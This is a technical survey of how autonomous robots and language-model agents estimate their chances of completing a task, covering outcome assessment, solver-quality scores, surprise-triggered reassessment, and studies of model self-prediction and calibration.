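Israelsen and colleagues set z\* at 0, the break-even point, for the doughnut truck. The truck earns 1,000 for arriving and loses 100 for every step, so it at least breaks even if it arrives within ten steps without being caught. In 10,000 simulated runs on a typical road network, the gang caught the truck slightly more often than it arrived, and I_O was negative. The truck was using the best possible policy, so the score was low because the task was difficult.

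They also compared three road networks, with 1,000 runs on each. The score showed no chance of success where the gang could always cut the truck off. It was higher where the truck had a few ways through, and much higher where it had several escape routes.

### Outcomes other than reward

Total reward combines several aims into one score. The truck loses points with every step, so under its best policy it may take risks to arrive sooner. Israelsen and colleagues note that the score mostly measures the truck's ability to arrive quickly and is a poor measure of its ability to avoid the gang.

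*Generalized Outcome Assessment* (GOA) lets the evaluator rank any set of outcomes from worst to best and choose the lowest acceptable rank. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, give the example of a user who wants a task finished within 60 seconds, so finishing in 45 is better than finishing in 65. The calculation uses the ranks in place of rewards:

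U = Σ (z − z\* + 1) · P(z), over outcomes at or above z\*

L = Σ (z\* − z) · P(z), over outcomes below z\*

GOA = U / (U + L)

P(z) is the share of simulated runs that end in outcome z. The extra 1 ensures that an outcome exactly at the threshold counts as a success. GOA ranges from 0 to 1, and Conlon and colleagues translate it into five labels, from "very bad confidence" below 0.25 to "very good confidence" at 0.75 or above.

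The last line corrects a slip in the paper, where the printed formula applies an S-shaped curve to the ratio U/L without first taking its logarithm. Because the ratio is never negative, the printed score could never fall below 0.5, so the robot could not report bad confidence.

GOA is not a probability of success, although it looks like one. Suppose a robot has three parcels to deliver and must deliver at least two. If it delivers exactly two in 70% of runs and none in the rest, U is 0.7, L is 0.6 and GOA is 0.54, which Conlon and colleagues would label "fair". If it instead delivers all three in 70% of runs and one in the rest, its chance of meeting the standard is still 70%, but GOA is 0.82, or "very good".

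When only success or failure matters, the plain odds are easier to interpret, and anyone can check them by counting successes. Israelsen and colleagues recommend the plain odds for such tasks.

### Comparing the solver with a better one

A simulation forecasts the outcome of one particular policy, and a truck with limited computing time may have a poor policy. Solver quality measures how the truck's solver, the *candidate*, compares with a *trusted solver*, which has more time or computing power but doesn't have to be perfect.

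The truck doesn't have time to run the trusted solver before each delivery. If it did, it would use the solver's better policy. Engineers instead run the solver in advance on a set of training tasks, then train a *surrogate model* to predict its results on new tasks from features such as the number of intersections. Israelsen and colleagues borrowed this idea from research on predicting how long an algorithm will take to solve a new problem.

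The researchers compare the total rewards from simulated runs of each solver's policy, since any policy can be simulated. Comparing the policies state by state often isn't possible, because two solvers may represent the states differently, or one may cover only the states that the truck is likely to reach.

If μ_C and μ_T are the average rewards of the candidate and the trusted solver, the score is

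f = |μ_C − μ_T| / (r_H − r_L)

M = sign(μ_C − μ_T) · √f · H

I_S = 2 / (1 + e^(−5M))

H is the Hellinger distance, which measures how much two distributions differ. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The sign shows which solver did better. The highest and lowest rewards in the training data, r_H and r_L, put the difference in proportion, since a one-point gap matters little if rewards range from −1,000 to 1,000. I_S runs from 0 to 2, and a score of 1 means the solvers are equally good.

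These formulas also differ from the printed ones. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* subtracts the averages in the opposite order, which would give a worse candidate a score above 1, although the paper's table gives such a candidate 0.667. It also divides M by 5 where it should multiply. With division, I_S would only rise from 0.90 to 1.10 as M went from −1 to 1, although according to the text it should be close to its limits at those values of M. The 2018 paper by Israelsen and colleagues has the averages in the right order but also divides by 5.

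Suppose the trusted solver averages 500 points and the candidate 300, both with a standard deviation of 200. If both distributions are bell-shaped, H is about 0.34. If rewards in the training data range from −2,000 to 2,000, f is 0.05 and I_S is 0.81. If the rewards span only 1,000 points, f is 0.2 and I_S falls to 0.63. The score therefore depends on the choice of training tasks, and a single task with an extreme reward would bring every candidate's score closer to 1.

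The assumption that results follow a bell curve is also doubtful for the truck, because its results tend to form two clusters, one for deliveries and one for captures. Israelsen and colleagues admit that the assumption sometimes fits poorly, but they found that it often keeps enough information to be useful.

### The road-network experiments

Israelsen and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the truck's solver looked. They tested depths from 1 to 10 steps on a network with 13 intersections and used the depth-9 solver as the trusted one. Solvers with depths of 6 or more did about as well as the trusted solver, and those with depths of 1 to 3 did much worse.

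On a network with 45 intersections, the trusted solver looked 25 steps ahead. Of the other depths tested, only 22 and 28 came close to matching it. Solvers with depths of 7 and 10 did very badly, although similar depths had been enough on the smaller network. An engineer who had tested the truck only on the small network would have been overconfident about it on the large one.

Looking further ahead did not always help. On the large network, a solver that looked only one step ahead scored 0.83, better than the solvers with depths from 4 to 19. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the solvers with intermediate depths detected enough of the danger to make the truck wait, and it lost points while waiting. The one-step solver didn't look far enough ahead to cause this delay.

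These comparisons didn't test the surrogate model, because the researchers ran the trusted solver directly. They used the surrogate in further experiments on the small network, where they varied the probability that the truck would follow its planned route at each step. The trusted solver looked 8 steps ahead. A solver that looked only 3 steps ahead scored slightly above 1 when the truck went the right way a quarter of the time, and slightly below 1 when it did so three quarters of the time, presumably because planning far ahead helps less when the truck rarely follows the plan.

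A score above 1 can mean that the candidate is unusually good, that the trusted solver is poor at this kind of task, or that the surrogate mispredicted the trusted solver's results. In 2018, Israelsen and colleagues recommended that the surrogate also report how uncertain its predictions are, so that users would know where to trust them. This matters because the surrogate they later described in detail used only two features, the number of intersections and the reliability of the truck's movements. Its inputs did not include the distance to the destination or how close the gang started.

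### Reading the two scores together

A low outcome score means the task is hard if the policy is the best possible one. Otherwise, the low score could come from a poor policy, as in the earlier example of the solver that stopped before it had finished working out a policy.

In 2018, Israelsen and colleagues used an analogy with athletes to explain why trust in the outcome score depends on solver quality. A very capable athlete may know that the team is too far behind to win, which corresponds to high solver quality and a low outcome score, while a weak and naive athlete may misjudge the team's chances.

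The comparison with the weak athlete is imperfect, because the truck estimates its chances by simulating the policy it has rather than from a feeling of ability. The results therefore already include the solver's mistakes. If the outcome score is high and solver quality is low, the truck should still do well, provided its model is right and it follows the policy it simulated. A better solver might improve the outcome, but the dispatcher could reasonably send the truck.

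Solver quality matters most when the outcome score is low. If solver quality is high, the dispatcher should cancel the delivery or relax the standard. If solver quality is low, the truck should plan for longer and then simulate the delivery again.

### The cost of simulation and the errors it inherits

The computation needed for outcome assessment grows with the number of simulated runs multiplied by the maximum number of steps per run. More runs make the estimate more precise, but each additional run helps less. If the true chance of success is 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 runs and 0.5 with 10,000.

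Each step can also take a lot of computation. In *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models* (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2022), the agent plans again at every step of every simulated run, comparing many possible sequences of actions each time. Solver quality also requires running the trusted solver on the training tasks and fitting the surrogate, though engineers can do both in advance. Conlon and colleagues warn that GOA can take too much computation to repeat constantly while a robot is moving.

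Running more simulations doesn't correct a wrong model. Suppose a successful delivery earns 500 points and a capture loses 1,200. If the truck's model gives a 10% chance of capture, I_O is 0.58. If the true chance is 40%, I_O should be −0.23. A million simulations with the wrong model would still give a score of about 0.58, only more precisely.

*Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* describes a direct test of this, in which a simulated delivery robot had to choose one of three destinations on a 50-by-50 grid scattered with craters and patches of dust. Craters damaged the robot, and dust made its movements less predictable. The robot used GOA to pick the destination it was most likely to reach safely, and attempted 100 deliveries under each condition.

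When the robot's map was correct, choosing by GOA led to significantly more deliveries than choosing at random. The researchers then moved the obstacles after ten steps without updating the map. A robot that reassessed its chances when its observations stopped matching its predictions made significantly more deliveries than one that kept its first estimate, which was based on the outdated map.

The result with the correct map is a best case, because the robot's model was a copy of the simulated world, with the same rules of movement and the location of every obstacle. No real robot has a model that good, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage would remain if the model had ordinary errors.

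Israelsen and colleagues' check of their scores has a similar limitation. They generated 500 road networks and excluded 159 because the roads were too dense or the truck started too close to the gang or its destination. For each of the other 341, they calculated both scores and simulated one delivery. Deliveries succeeded more often when both scores were high. But each delivery's result came from the same simulated distribution that produced the outcome score, so some agreement was almost guaranteed. The check shows that the formulas summarise the simulations sensibly, but it doesn't test whether the simulations match real roads.

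When engineers can't write down the transition probabilities, an agent can learn them from data. Acharya and colleagues trained a neural network on records of an agent taking random actions, so that it learned how the environment responds regardless of the task. Given only an observation of the starting state, the network forecasts everything that follows. Each forecast state becomes part of the input for the next, so small errors can build up over a long task. Acharya and colleagues therefore gave the network a memory of earlier steps and trained it to predict whole sequences.

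The network produces a range of possible runs, which the agent can turn into a statement such as "80% confidence in reaching the target location within 10 minutes". The network's training data comes from random actions, which may rarely lead to the situations a skilled agent gets into, so the forecasts are likely to be least reliable there.

Some agents have no model with which to simulate a task. In *model-free* reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions tend to lead to rewards, without learning to predict what each action will do. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that full forecasts of the outcome are much harder to obtain for such agents. In their formulas, they also assume that the agent perceives its surroundings correctly, so a truck with a faulty camera could simulate the delivery perfectly but from the wrong starting point.

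## Before the task: asking a language model whether it will succeed

A coding agent can't simulate a repair 10,000 times the way the doughnut truck simulates a delivery, because it has no model that gives the probable result of each edit. It could attempt the repair many times and count the successes, but that would take far more work than doing the job once.

Researchers have tried four methods that require less computation. They can ask the model directly, in which case its estimate is based on the task description and whatever it learned in training. They can let it look through the project's files before it answers. Without asking the model, they can also predict success from its internal activations just after it has processed the task description, or from a record of which earlier tasks it or other models completed.

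In the first two methods, the model states its own confidence, and that number isn't fitted to its actual results. The methods that use activations or a record usually train a separate predictor on tasks with known outcomes, so the predictor also learns roughly how often the model succeeds. Overconfidence is therefore mainly a problem when the model states the number itself.

### The direct question

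In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (December 2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked language models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. They showed each model a task, told it not to solve it yet, and asked it to reply with only the percentage chance that it would succeed in a single attempt. They warned the model that predicting success and then failing would be "a very costly mistake". In a separate run, the same model wrote the code, and automatic tests checked it.

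The models came from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. All overestimated the share of tasks they would solve, but most were still better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve.

Barkan and colleagues expected more capable models to predict their own success better. To test this, they ranked the models within each family by average score on four general benchmarks. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell with every step up in capability, and AUROC seemed to improve. The Llama and GPT models showed no trend in either. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models.

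Some of these were reasoning models, which write out hidden working before they reply. Each BigCodeBench task asks for one function, so a reasoning model could write and check the whole function in its hidden working before stating its confidence. It would then be judging finished code instead of forecasting its success. Barkan and colleagues therefore set the reasoning allowance to zero for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.5, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1.

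This ensured that the models gave their estimates before attempting the task, but it also took away the reasoning they would normally use to make a careful forecast, which Barkan and colleagues consider a significant limitation. The limitation matters less for long tasks, because a model can't complete a repair in its hidden reasoning if the repair depends on files it hasn't opened and tests it hasn't run.

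Barkan and colleagues did not compare the models with people, but they point to work by Trent Cash and colleagues, who asked people and language models to predict their own success on trivia questions and on interpreting drawings. The models told their successes from their failures about as well as people did, or better, with AUROC values similar to those on the Python tasks. People might therefore do no better on the Python tasks, though neither study tested this. Poor estimates can still be harmful, since an overconfident model accepts jobs it should decline.

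### A look at the files first

In a February 2026 study, Kaddour and colleagues gave the assessing agent more information. They randomly selected 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of repairs and additions to real software projects. The average task requires changing 107 lines across about four files, and an attempt can take around 15 minutes. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and a separate run of the same model estimated the chance of success.

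Before the attempt, the assessing agent could read files, search the code and look at the history of changes, but it could not edit anything or run code. Kaddour and colleagues worried that an agent that could try out a fix would judge its own half-finished fix rather than the difficulty of the task.

An agent can find a specific risk by looking at the files. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to the qutebrowser web browser. The agent estimated a 45% chance of success because the fix depended on the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software the browser is built on, and it had no reference for looking up that name. The attempt failed.

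Most of the estimates were much less useful than that one. The last column of the table shows the author's calculation of the Brier score someone would get by ignoring the tasks and giving the model's base rate of success every time.

| Model | Tasks completed | Mean estimate | AUROC (95% interval) | Brier score | Brier score from the base rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 0.62 (0.50 to 0.75) | 0.33 | 0.23 |
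| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 0.64 (0.49 to 0.78) | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.17 |

All three models did worse than the constant guess. Gemini's estimates averaged 99%, which left almost no room to rate one task above another. GPT and Claude varied their estimates, but with only 100 tasks the intervals are wide enough to include chance. Barkan and colleagues used many more tasks, so their results are better evidence that models can distinguish tasks they will complete from tasks they will fail at all.

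The models' forecasts were usually wrong even when all three agreed. If an estimate above 50% counts as a forecast of success, they agreed on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared forecasts were right.

We can't tell from these results whether looking at the files helped, because Kaddour and colleagues didn't test the agent with only the task description, and their tasks were much harder than the short functions in BigCodeBench.

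Coding agents have also been asked to make a related prediction, how many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) they would use on a task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (April 2026) reports that this was difficult for every model tested. Making the prediction also used tokens, which added to the total cost.

### Newer models and easier comparisons

The most recent measurements, from November 2026, cover eight models that Yang and colleagues tested in simulated rooms, including versions of GPT-6.1 and Claude 5.5. These models gave their confidence that a forecast was right, not that they would succeed. But before their first action they generally expected to meet nearly all of the task's requirements, so the two kinds of confidence were often close in practice.

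AUROC ranged from 0.72 for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 0.87 for GPT-6 Luna, well above the figures for the SWE-bench Pro tasks. Calibration was still poor, with expected calibration error ranging from 0.14 for GPT-6.1 Terra, the best of the eight models, to 0.55 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the worst.

Newer models alone don't explain the higher AUROC. Of the 100 tasks, 15 asked for a simple bodily action, such as waving, and 35 combined several goals that the agent had to meet together or in order. An agent can get a good AUROC by noticing that waving is easier than mopping up a stain and then sitting down. The SWE-bench Pro tasks are harder to rank because they are all substantial repairs.

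How well an agent's confidence predicts success can depend heavily on which attempts are compared. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (October 2026) describes agents built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, doing household tasks in a text-based simulation. In the first few steps, the untrained agents' confidence separated tasks that tended to succeed from tasks that tended to fail, with an AUROC of about 0.83. For successful and failed attempts at the same task, confidence at the first step had an AUROC of 0.53 in one set of results and 0.40 in another.

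A perfect forecaster would score near 0.5 in the second comparison, because two attempts at the same task look identical before the agent has done anything. If the agent completes the task half the time, the right estimate is 50% before both attempts, even though one will succeed and the other will fail. An estimate made in advance can rank tasks by the agent's chance of success, but it can't predict which attempts at the same task will succeed.

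### Reading the model's activations

As a language model reads a task, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small statistical model, usually a weighted sum, that predicts something from those numbers. To build a probe that predicts success, researchers run the language model on many tasks, record which ones it solves, and fit the weights so the sum is high for solved tasks and low for the rest. They then test the probe on new tasks.

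The probe can make its prediction after the last word of the task and before the first word of the response. This avoids the problem Barkan and colleagues had with reasoning models, because any reasoning comes after the prediction.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, February 2026) tested such probes on mathematics and programming problems. It also tested predictions made from the text alone, using either the problem's length or its words. These controls matter because a probe might only be detecting that the model tends to fail on long problems or geometry problems. The table gives some of the AUROC results.

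| Model and type of problem | Share solved | Probe | Words in the problem | Length of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 72% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| GPT-OSS-20B with low reasoning, mathematics | 87% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B with high reasoning, mathematics | 92% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, programming | 15% | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, programming | 30% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

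In the first row, success meant that a single attempt was correct. For GPT-OSS-20B, it meant that the majority answer out of five was correct, and for the programming problems, that at least one of five programs was correct.

On mathematics, the probe picked up information about the model's chances of success that the problem's wording didn't provide. On programming, predictions based on the wording alone were nearly as good as the probe's for one model and slightly better for the other, so much of what made success predictable was in the text of the problem.

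More reasoning made GPT-OSS-20B better at mathematics but made its success harder to predict. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the signal is still there but a weighted sum can't detect it, and a small neural network did raise the AUROC at high reasoning from 0.64 to 0.76. But the neural network did much worse than the weighted sum at predicting how often the model solves each problem. Another possibility is that when a model reasons for longer, more of the outcome depends on what happens after the probe is applied.

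Lugoloobi and colleagues also used competition problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. Probes on the model's activations predicted these ratings with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted how often the model itself solved each problem with correlations of only 0.40 to 0.64. The activations seem to encode what people find hard more clearly than what the model finds hard. Even so, the probe trained on the model's results predicted the model's failures better than the student-based ratings did.

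Two other papers also found the signal before the model writes anything. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (May 2026) reported AUROC values of 0.89 to 0.96 for probes that predicted whether each of six models would fail a task without tools, such as a search engine or calculator. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (June 2026) found a signal in programming tasks that remained after controlling for prompt length, although length alone also predicted success better than chance.

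Those tests mostly concern single responses. For agents that act over many rounds, an early reading can be much less informative. *Doomed from the Start*, published in July 2026, describes probes that read small models after each round. In a crafting game, the probes had AUROC values of 0.86 and 0.81 after the first round. In a simulated online shop, one agent's probe scored only 0.59 after the first round but 0.90 after the third, and another agent's probe began near chance.

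Coding agents have even longer runs. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, also from July, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) probed two models as they worked on real software projects. The probes could predict the results of future edits better than chance up to about 25 steps ahead, while a typical run lasted 52 steps. If the same limit applied at the start of a run, a probe could predict results up to about the halfway point. This is this report's extrapolation, since Silva and colleagues took their readings while the agents were working.

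### Whether a model knows more about itself than others do

*Privileged knowledge*, meaning information about its own chances that no outsider can get, would be a good reason to ask the agent itself. To test for this, researchers can have a second model predict the first one's success from the same task. If the second model predicts just as well, the first has no advantage from being the one that will do the work.

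In *Generalized Correctness Models* (September 2025), Xiao, Patil and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict whether Llama would correctly answer questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Neither model saw Llama's answers. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's were right 78.2%.

Llama answered about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting "yes" would have done as well as either model. This left little room for privileged knowledge to affect the two figures, which makes the tie less meaningful. Xiao and colleagues found similar ties when the models predicted Qwen's results and in tests on other model families.

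Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues designed a more sensitive test in *Masked by Consensus* (April 2026). They used probes to predict whether a model would answer each question correctly, either from its own activations or from another model's activations on the same question. Across all the questions, a model's own activations gave no reliable advantage in AUROC.

But similar models tend to get the same questions right, about 80% of the time on factual questions and 75% on mathematics. A probe can therefore predict model A's success from model B's activations just by detecting whether B will succeed. To remove this shortcut, Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own activations then gave better predictions than the other model's on factual questions, but still gave no advantage on mathematics.

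The advantage on factual questions was small. When a larger model was added to the comparison, it was at most 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over the layers. Ashuach and colleagues think the advantage reflects whether the model retrieved a particular fact from memory, which differs between models. The difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on its structure, which any capable model can detect.

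They didn't test programming, which probably requires both reasoning like that used in mathematics, to follow the logic of a repair, and recall, to remember the exact name of a Chromium setting. If their explanation is right, asking the agent itself would help most with the risk of faulty recall.

Researchers have also tested whether models have special insight into their own behaviour in general. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (August 2026) reported that models had no consistent advantage in predicting themselves. A stronger Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, although two other models did have an advantage in predicting themselves on one task.

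The main evidence on the other side is *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (February 2026), which compared a model's explanations of its answers with those of a different model that had given the same answers. The model's own explanations were more useful for predicting what it would do in other cases, even when the other model was stronger. But a model writes such an explanation after it has answered, so this doesn't show that it can forecast its success beforehand.

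Even if a model does predict its own behaviour better than other models can, the advantage needn't come from introspection. In experiments by Felix Binder and colleagues, models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (January 2026) attributes this to a model's access to the concepts it has learned, and argues that the model need not be aware of its own processing.

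### Predicting from a record

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, September 2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with predictions based on other models' results. It tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on nine kinds of behaviour. One was capability, measured as the share of exam questions a model answers correctly in each subject. The table shows the correlation between each kind of prediction and a model's actual scores across subjects, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

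| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's scores |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the subject | 0.06 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact questions | 0.43 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the exact questions | 0.40 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged | 0.62 |
| Other models' actual scores, averaged | 0.83 |

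Seeing the questions improved the predictions a great deal, but asking the model about itself instead of AI agents in general made almost no difference. The average of the other models' predictions was better still. Averaging removes some of the random errors in individual forecasts, so this doesn't show that any one of the other models predicted the model's success better than the model itself did.

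Mostly the same subjects were hard for all the models. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation in capability was specific to the individual model. This makes capability a poor place to look for self-knowledge, because each model shares most of its strengths and weaknesses with the others. It also explains why people can forecast a model's success well without asking it.

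When asked about itself, a model predicted higher scores than when asked about AI agents in general, so the first-person question may add to overconfidence. This bias doesn't seem to extend to everything a model produces. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (October 2026) reported that five leading models were no more optimistic about their own ideas for experiments than other models were about the same ideas. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.08.

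Showing a model its own measured results from other situations raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.19, averaged over the different kinds of behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, reached 0.28 with the same data. For capability alone, both did poorly, at 0.10 for the model and 0.19 for the analyst, perhaps because a score in law doesn't predict a score in chemistry well.

The best prediction of capability in the table, at 0.83, requires other models' results on questions in the same subjects. An engineer with a new fault in a private codebase has no such results to average. The nearest substitute is the agent's success rate on similar repairs. For the models that Kaddour and colleagues tested, using the model's success rate as the prediction for every task would have produced better Brier scores than asking the model for its chances.

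## During the task: noticing that the first estimate no longer holds

The doughnut truck's first estimate depends on what its model contained when the truck set off. If a bridge closes ten minutes later, the dispatcher still has a forecast that assumes the bridge is open.

Rerunning the simulations at every step to update the estimate can take longer than the task itself. In trials by Conlon and colleagues, a wheeled robot had to complete a drive within 60 seconds. One new assessment, consisting of only ten simulated drives, took 46 seconds on average. Repeating it every second for a minute would have taken about 46 minutes, most of it wasted because in most seconds nothing relevant changes. Comparing a new observation with predictions the robot had already made took 0.003 seconds. Conlon and colleagues therefore have the robot make this comparison constantly and rerun the simulations only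 when an observation is surprising enough.

### The surprise index

The *surprise index* of an observation is the total probability, under the agent's model, of all the events that were less likely than the one observed:

SI(e) = Σ P(e′), over all events e′ with P(e′) < P(e)

A surprise index near 0 means the observation was very surprising. The measure comes from J. Habbema's 1976 work on diagnosing combinations of diseases, according to *Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making* (Ratheesh, Dagan and colleagues, 2023).

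Suppose a robot's simulations give these probabilities for the number of craters it will see at step 12.

| Craters seen | Probability | Surprise index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.25 + 0.11 + 0.04 = 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.11 + 0.04 = 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.05, the robot would reassess its chances if it saw two or three craters.

The plain probability of an observation would be a poor trigger. A robot could be in any of thousands of places at step 12, each with a probability below 1%, so any location would look improbable. The index is low only if almost all the probability was on places at least as likely as the actual one. Ties can make the index misleadingly low, though. Every roll of a fair die has an index of 0, because no roll is less likely than any other.

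For a continuous quantity with a bell-shaped prediction, the index is the area in both tails beyond the observation, which equals a two-sided p-value. A robot that is two standard deviations from its predicted position has an index of about 0.046. If the model is right, the index is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a threshold of 0.05 produces a false alarm in 5% of checks. In the crater example the rate is 15%, because there are so few possible outcomes. Monitoring more quantities also adds false alarms. A robot that monitors three independent continuous quantities and reacts to the lowest index will have a false alarm in about 14% of checks.

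Ratheesh and colleagues tested this with a simulated spacecraft. The index averaged 0.5 when the spacecraft's sensor was as noisy as the model assumed. It fell towards 0 when the sensor was noisier than assumed and rose towards 1 when it was less noisy. An index that stays near 1 is therefore also a sign of a faulty model, one whose predictions are too vague.

Computing one index for many quantities together is hard, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. Ten sensors with ten possible readings each have ten billion. Ratheesh and colleagues derived an exact formula for the case where the observations jointly follow a bell curve. It starts from a distance,

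ε = (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)

where y is the list of observations, μ the list of predicted averages, and Σ a matrix of how much the observations should vary and how far they should vary together. The index is the probability that a chi-squared variable, with one degree of freedom for each number in y, exceeds ε.

Combining readings can reveal a problem that they don't show individually. If ten independent readings are each 1.5 standard deviations off, each has an index of 0.13, but their combined index is 0.013. Ratheesh and colleagues used the combined index on a spacecraft that a trained policy had to keep in orbit. The index averaged about 0.5 while the spacecraft followed the orbit and dropped when the spacecraft began to drift.

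### Reassessing only after a surprise

Conlon and colleagues' *Event-Triggered Generalized Outcome Assessment* (ET-GOA) combines the surprise index with Generalized Outcome Assessment (GOA), the score that compares simulated outcomes with the user's standard.

1. Before starting, the agent simulates the task several times from its current state.
2. For every future time step, it stores the predicted range of each quantity that the designers chose to monitor, such as the robot's position.
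3. It calculates a GOA score from the same simulations and reports it.
4. At each step of the real task, it compares what it observes with the stored prediction for that step and calculates a surprise index for each monitored quantity.
5. If the lowest index is below the threshold, it simulates the rest of the task from its current state, replaces the stored predictions and reports a new score. Otherwise it carries on.

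Without new predictions, a single delay would make every later position surprising. Treating each quantity separately avoids having too many combinations to consider, but it can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values. For example, a truck can be as far north as many of the simulated trucks and as far east as many others, yet be somewhere that none of them went.

In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, a delivery robot used ET-GOA, with a threshold of 0.05, to reassess its chances during the task. It monitored how many craters and dust patches it could see within ten squares, so it could register a surprise before reaching the danger. After each reassessment, it could switch to another of the three destinations. Reassessing improved the robot's results when the craters and dust had moved. When the map stayed correct, reassessing made no significant difference,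 as the researchers had expected.

Unexpected changes can also make success more likely. In a second experiment, the robot had one fixed destination. In 100 runs, obstacles appeared at step 10 and disappeared at step 30. In another 100, the robot started among obstacles, which disappeared at step 10, and new ones appeared at step 30. Its confidence fell when obstacles appeared and rose when they disappeared.

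### Trials with a real robot

Conlon and colleagues later tried the method on a small wheeled robot, first in simulation and then in a laboratory. The robot checked its position once a second. In the first condition, its model included a patch of rough ground on the route. In the second, the patch was still there, but the model left it out. In the third, something unexpectedly blocked the path. In the laboratory, sandbags served as the rough ground and a cardboard box as the obstacle. The table shows the average index over 20 runs in each condition.

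| Condition | Simulated robot | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rough ground, included in the model | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Rough ground, missing from the model | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Path unexpectedly blocked | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The order is the same in both columns, but the real sandbags were much less surprising than the simulated rough ground. The sandbags' average of 0.60 is far above a threshold of 0.05, so a robot with that threshold could easily have crossed them without reassessing.

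The values of 0.88 and 0.91 are suspiciously high. According to Ratheesh and colleagues' results, a model with the right amount of uncertainty should average about 0.5, and taking the lowest of several indices should lower the average further. The robot's predictions were therefore probably too vague, though neither paper makes this connection. Vague predictions reduce false alarms but make small deviations harder to detect.

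Further simulations tested seven thresholds from 0, where the robot kept its first estimate throughout, to 1, where it behaved much like a robot that reassesses constantly. Higher thresholds brought the reported confidence closer to a GOA score recalculated at every step (the correlation between threshold and error was −0.75) but took up more of the robot's time (a correlation of 0.86). The result shows how well ET-GOA imitates constant recalculation, but not how often the robot's confidence matched what happened.

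Conlon and colleagues suggest that a Mars rover might need a higher threshold to catch problems early, while a food delivery robot might need a lower one to avoid unnecessary stops.

The index indicates *when* the robot's chances may have changed, but not whether they are better or worse. The new simulation can show that only if the robot has added the cause of the surprise to its model. If a robot slows down on rough ground it can't recognise, the index will trigger a new simulation, but that simulation will assume smooth ground and may produce high confidence again. The researchers gave the robot a sensor that could detect the rough ground in the threshold simulations, and put machine-readable tags on the obstacles in the laboratory. Outside the laboratory, a robot might not be able to tell a cardboard box it can drive over from a concrete block of the same size.

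### Checking the designers' assumptions

*A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits* (Gautam, Whiting and colleagues, 2022) describes a second approach, *assumption-alignment tracking*, which doesn't need a simulator. The robot checks whether the conditions its designers relied on still hold.

Their simulated robot had to reach a charger in a maze within a time limit. One program built a map from an overhead camera, another planned a path, and a third steered. The designers listed the assumptions each program relied on, for example that the camera image was recent and not too noisy, that no other object was the same colour as the robot, and that the wheels turned at the expected speed. For nearly every assumption, they wrote a *checker*, a short piece of code that returns true or false at each moment.

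The robot then turns the results into a probability of success. It first predicts its completion time as if every assumption held. For each stretch of the path, it allows about four seconds to turn and 1.2 times the driving time at full speed. Next, it finds the 15 moments from past runs that most resemble the present one. Each has a multiplier, which is the run's actual completion time divided by the time predicted at that moment. The robot multiplies its current prediction by each multiplier and checks whether the result is within the time limit. If it now predicts 150 seconds and the limit is 220, a multiplier of 1.3 gives 195 seconds, which is a success, and a multiplier of 1.6 gives 240, which is a failure. The probability of success is the share of the 15 moments that give a success, with closer matches counting for more.

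Gautam and colleagues ran 41 simulations in each of four mazes while degrading the camera and the wheels. The robot took longer when the checkers detected more violations per unit of time, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.89. They then used two mazes as the robot's past experience and tested its predictions in the other two. Early in a run, the checkers separated successes from failures better than the robot's speed and progress did. Speed and progress became very informative later, and combining them with the checkers worked best overall.

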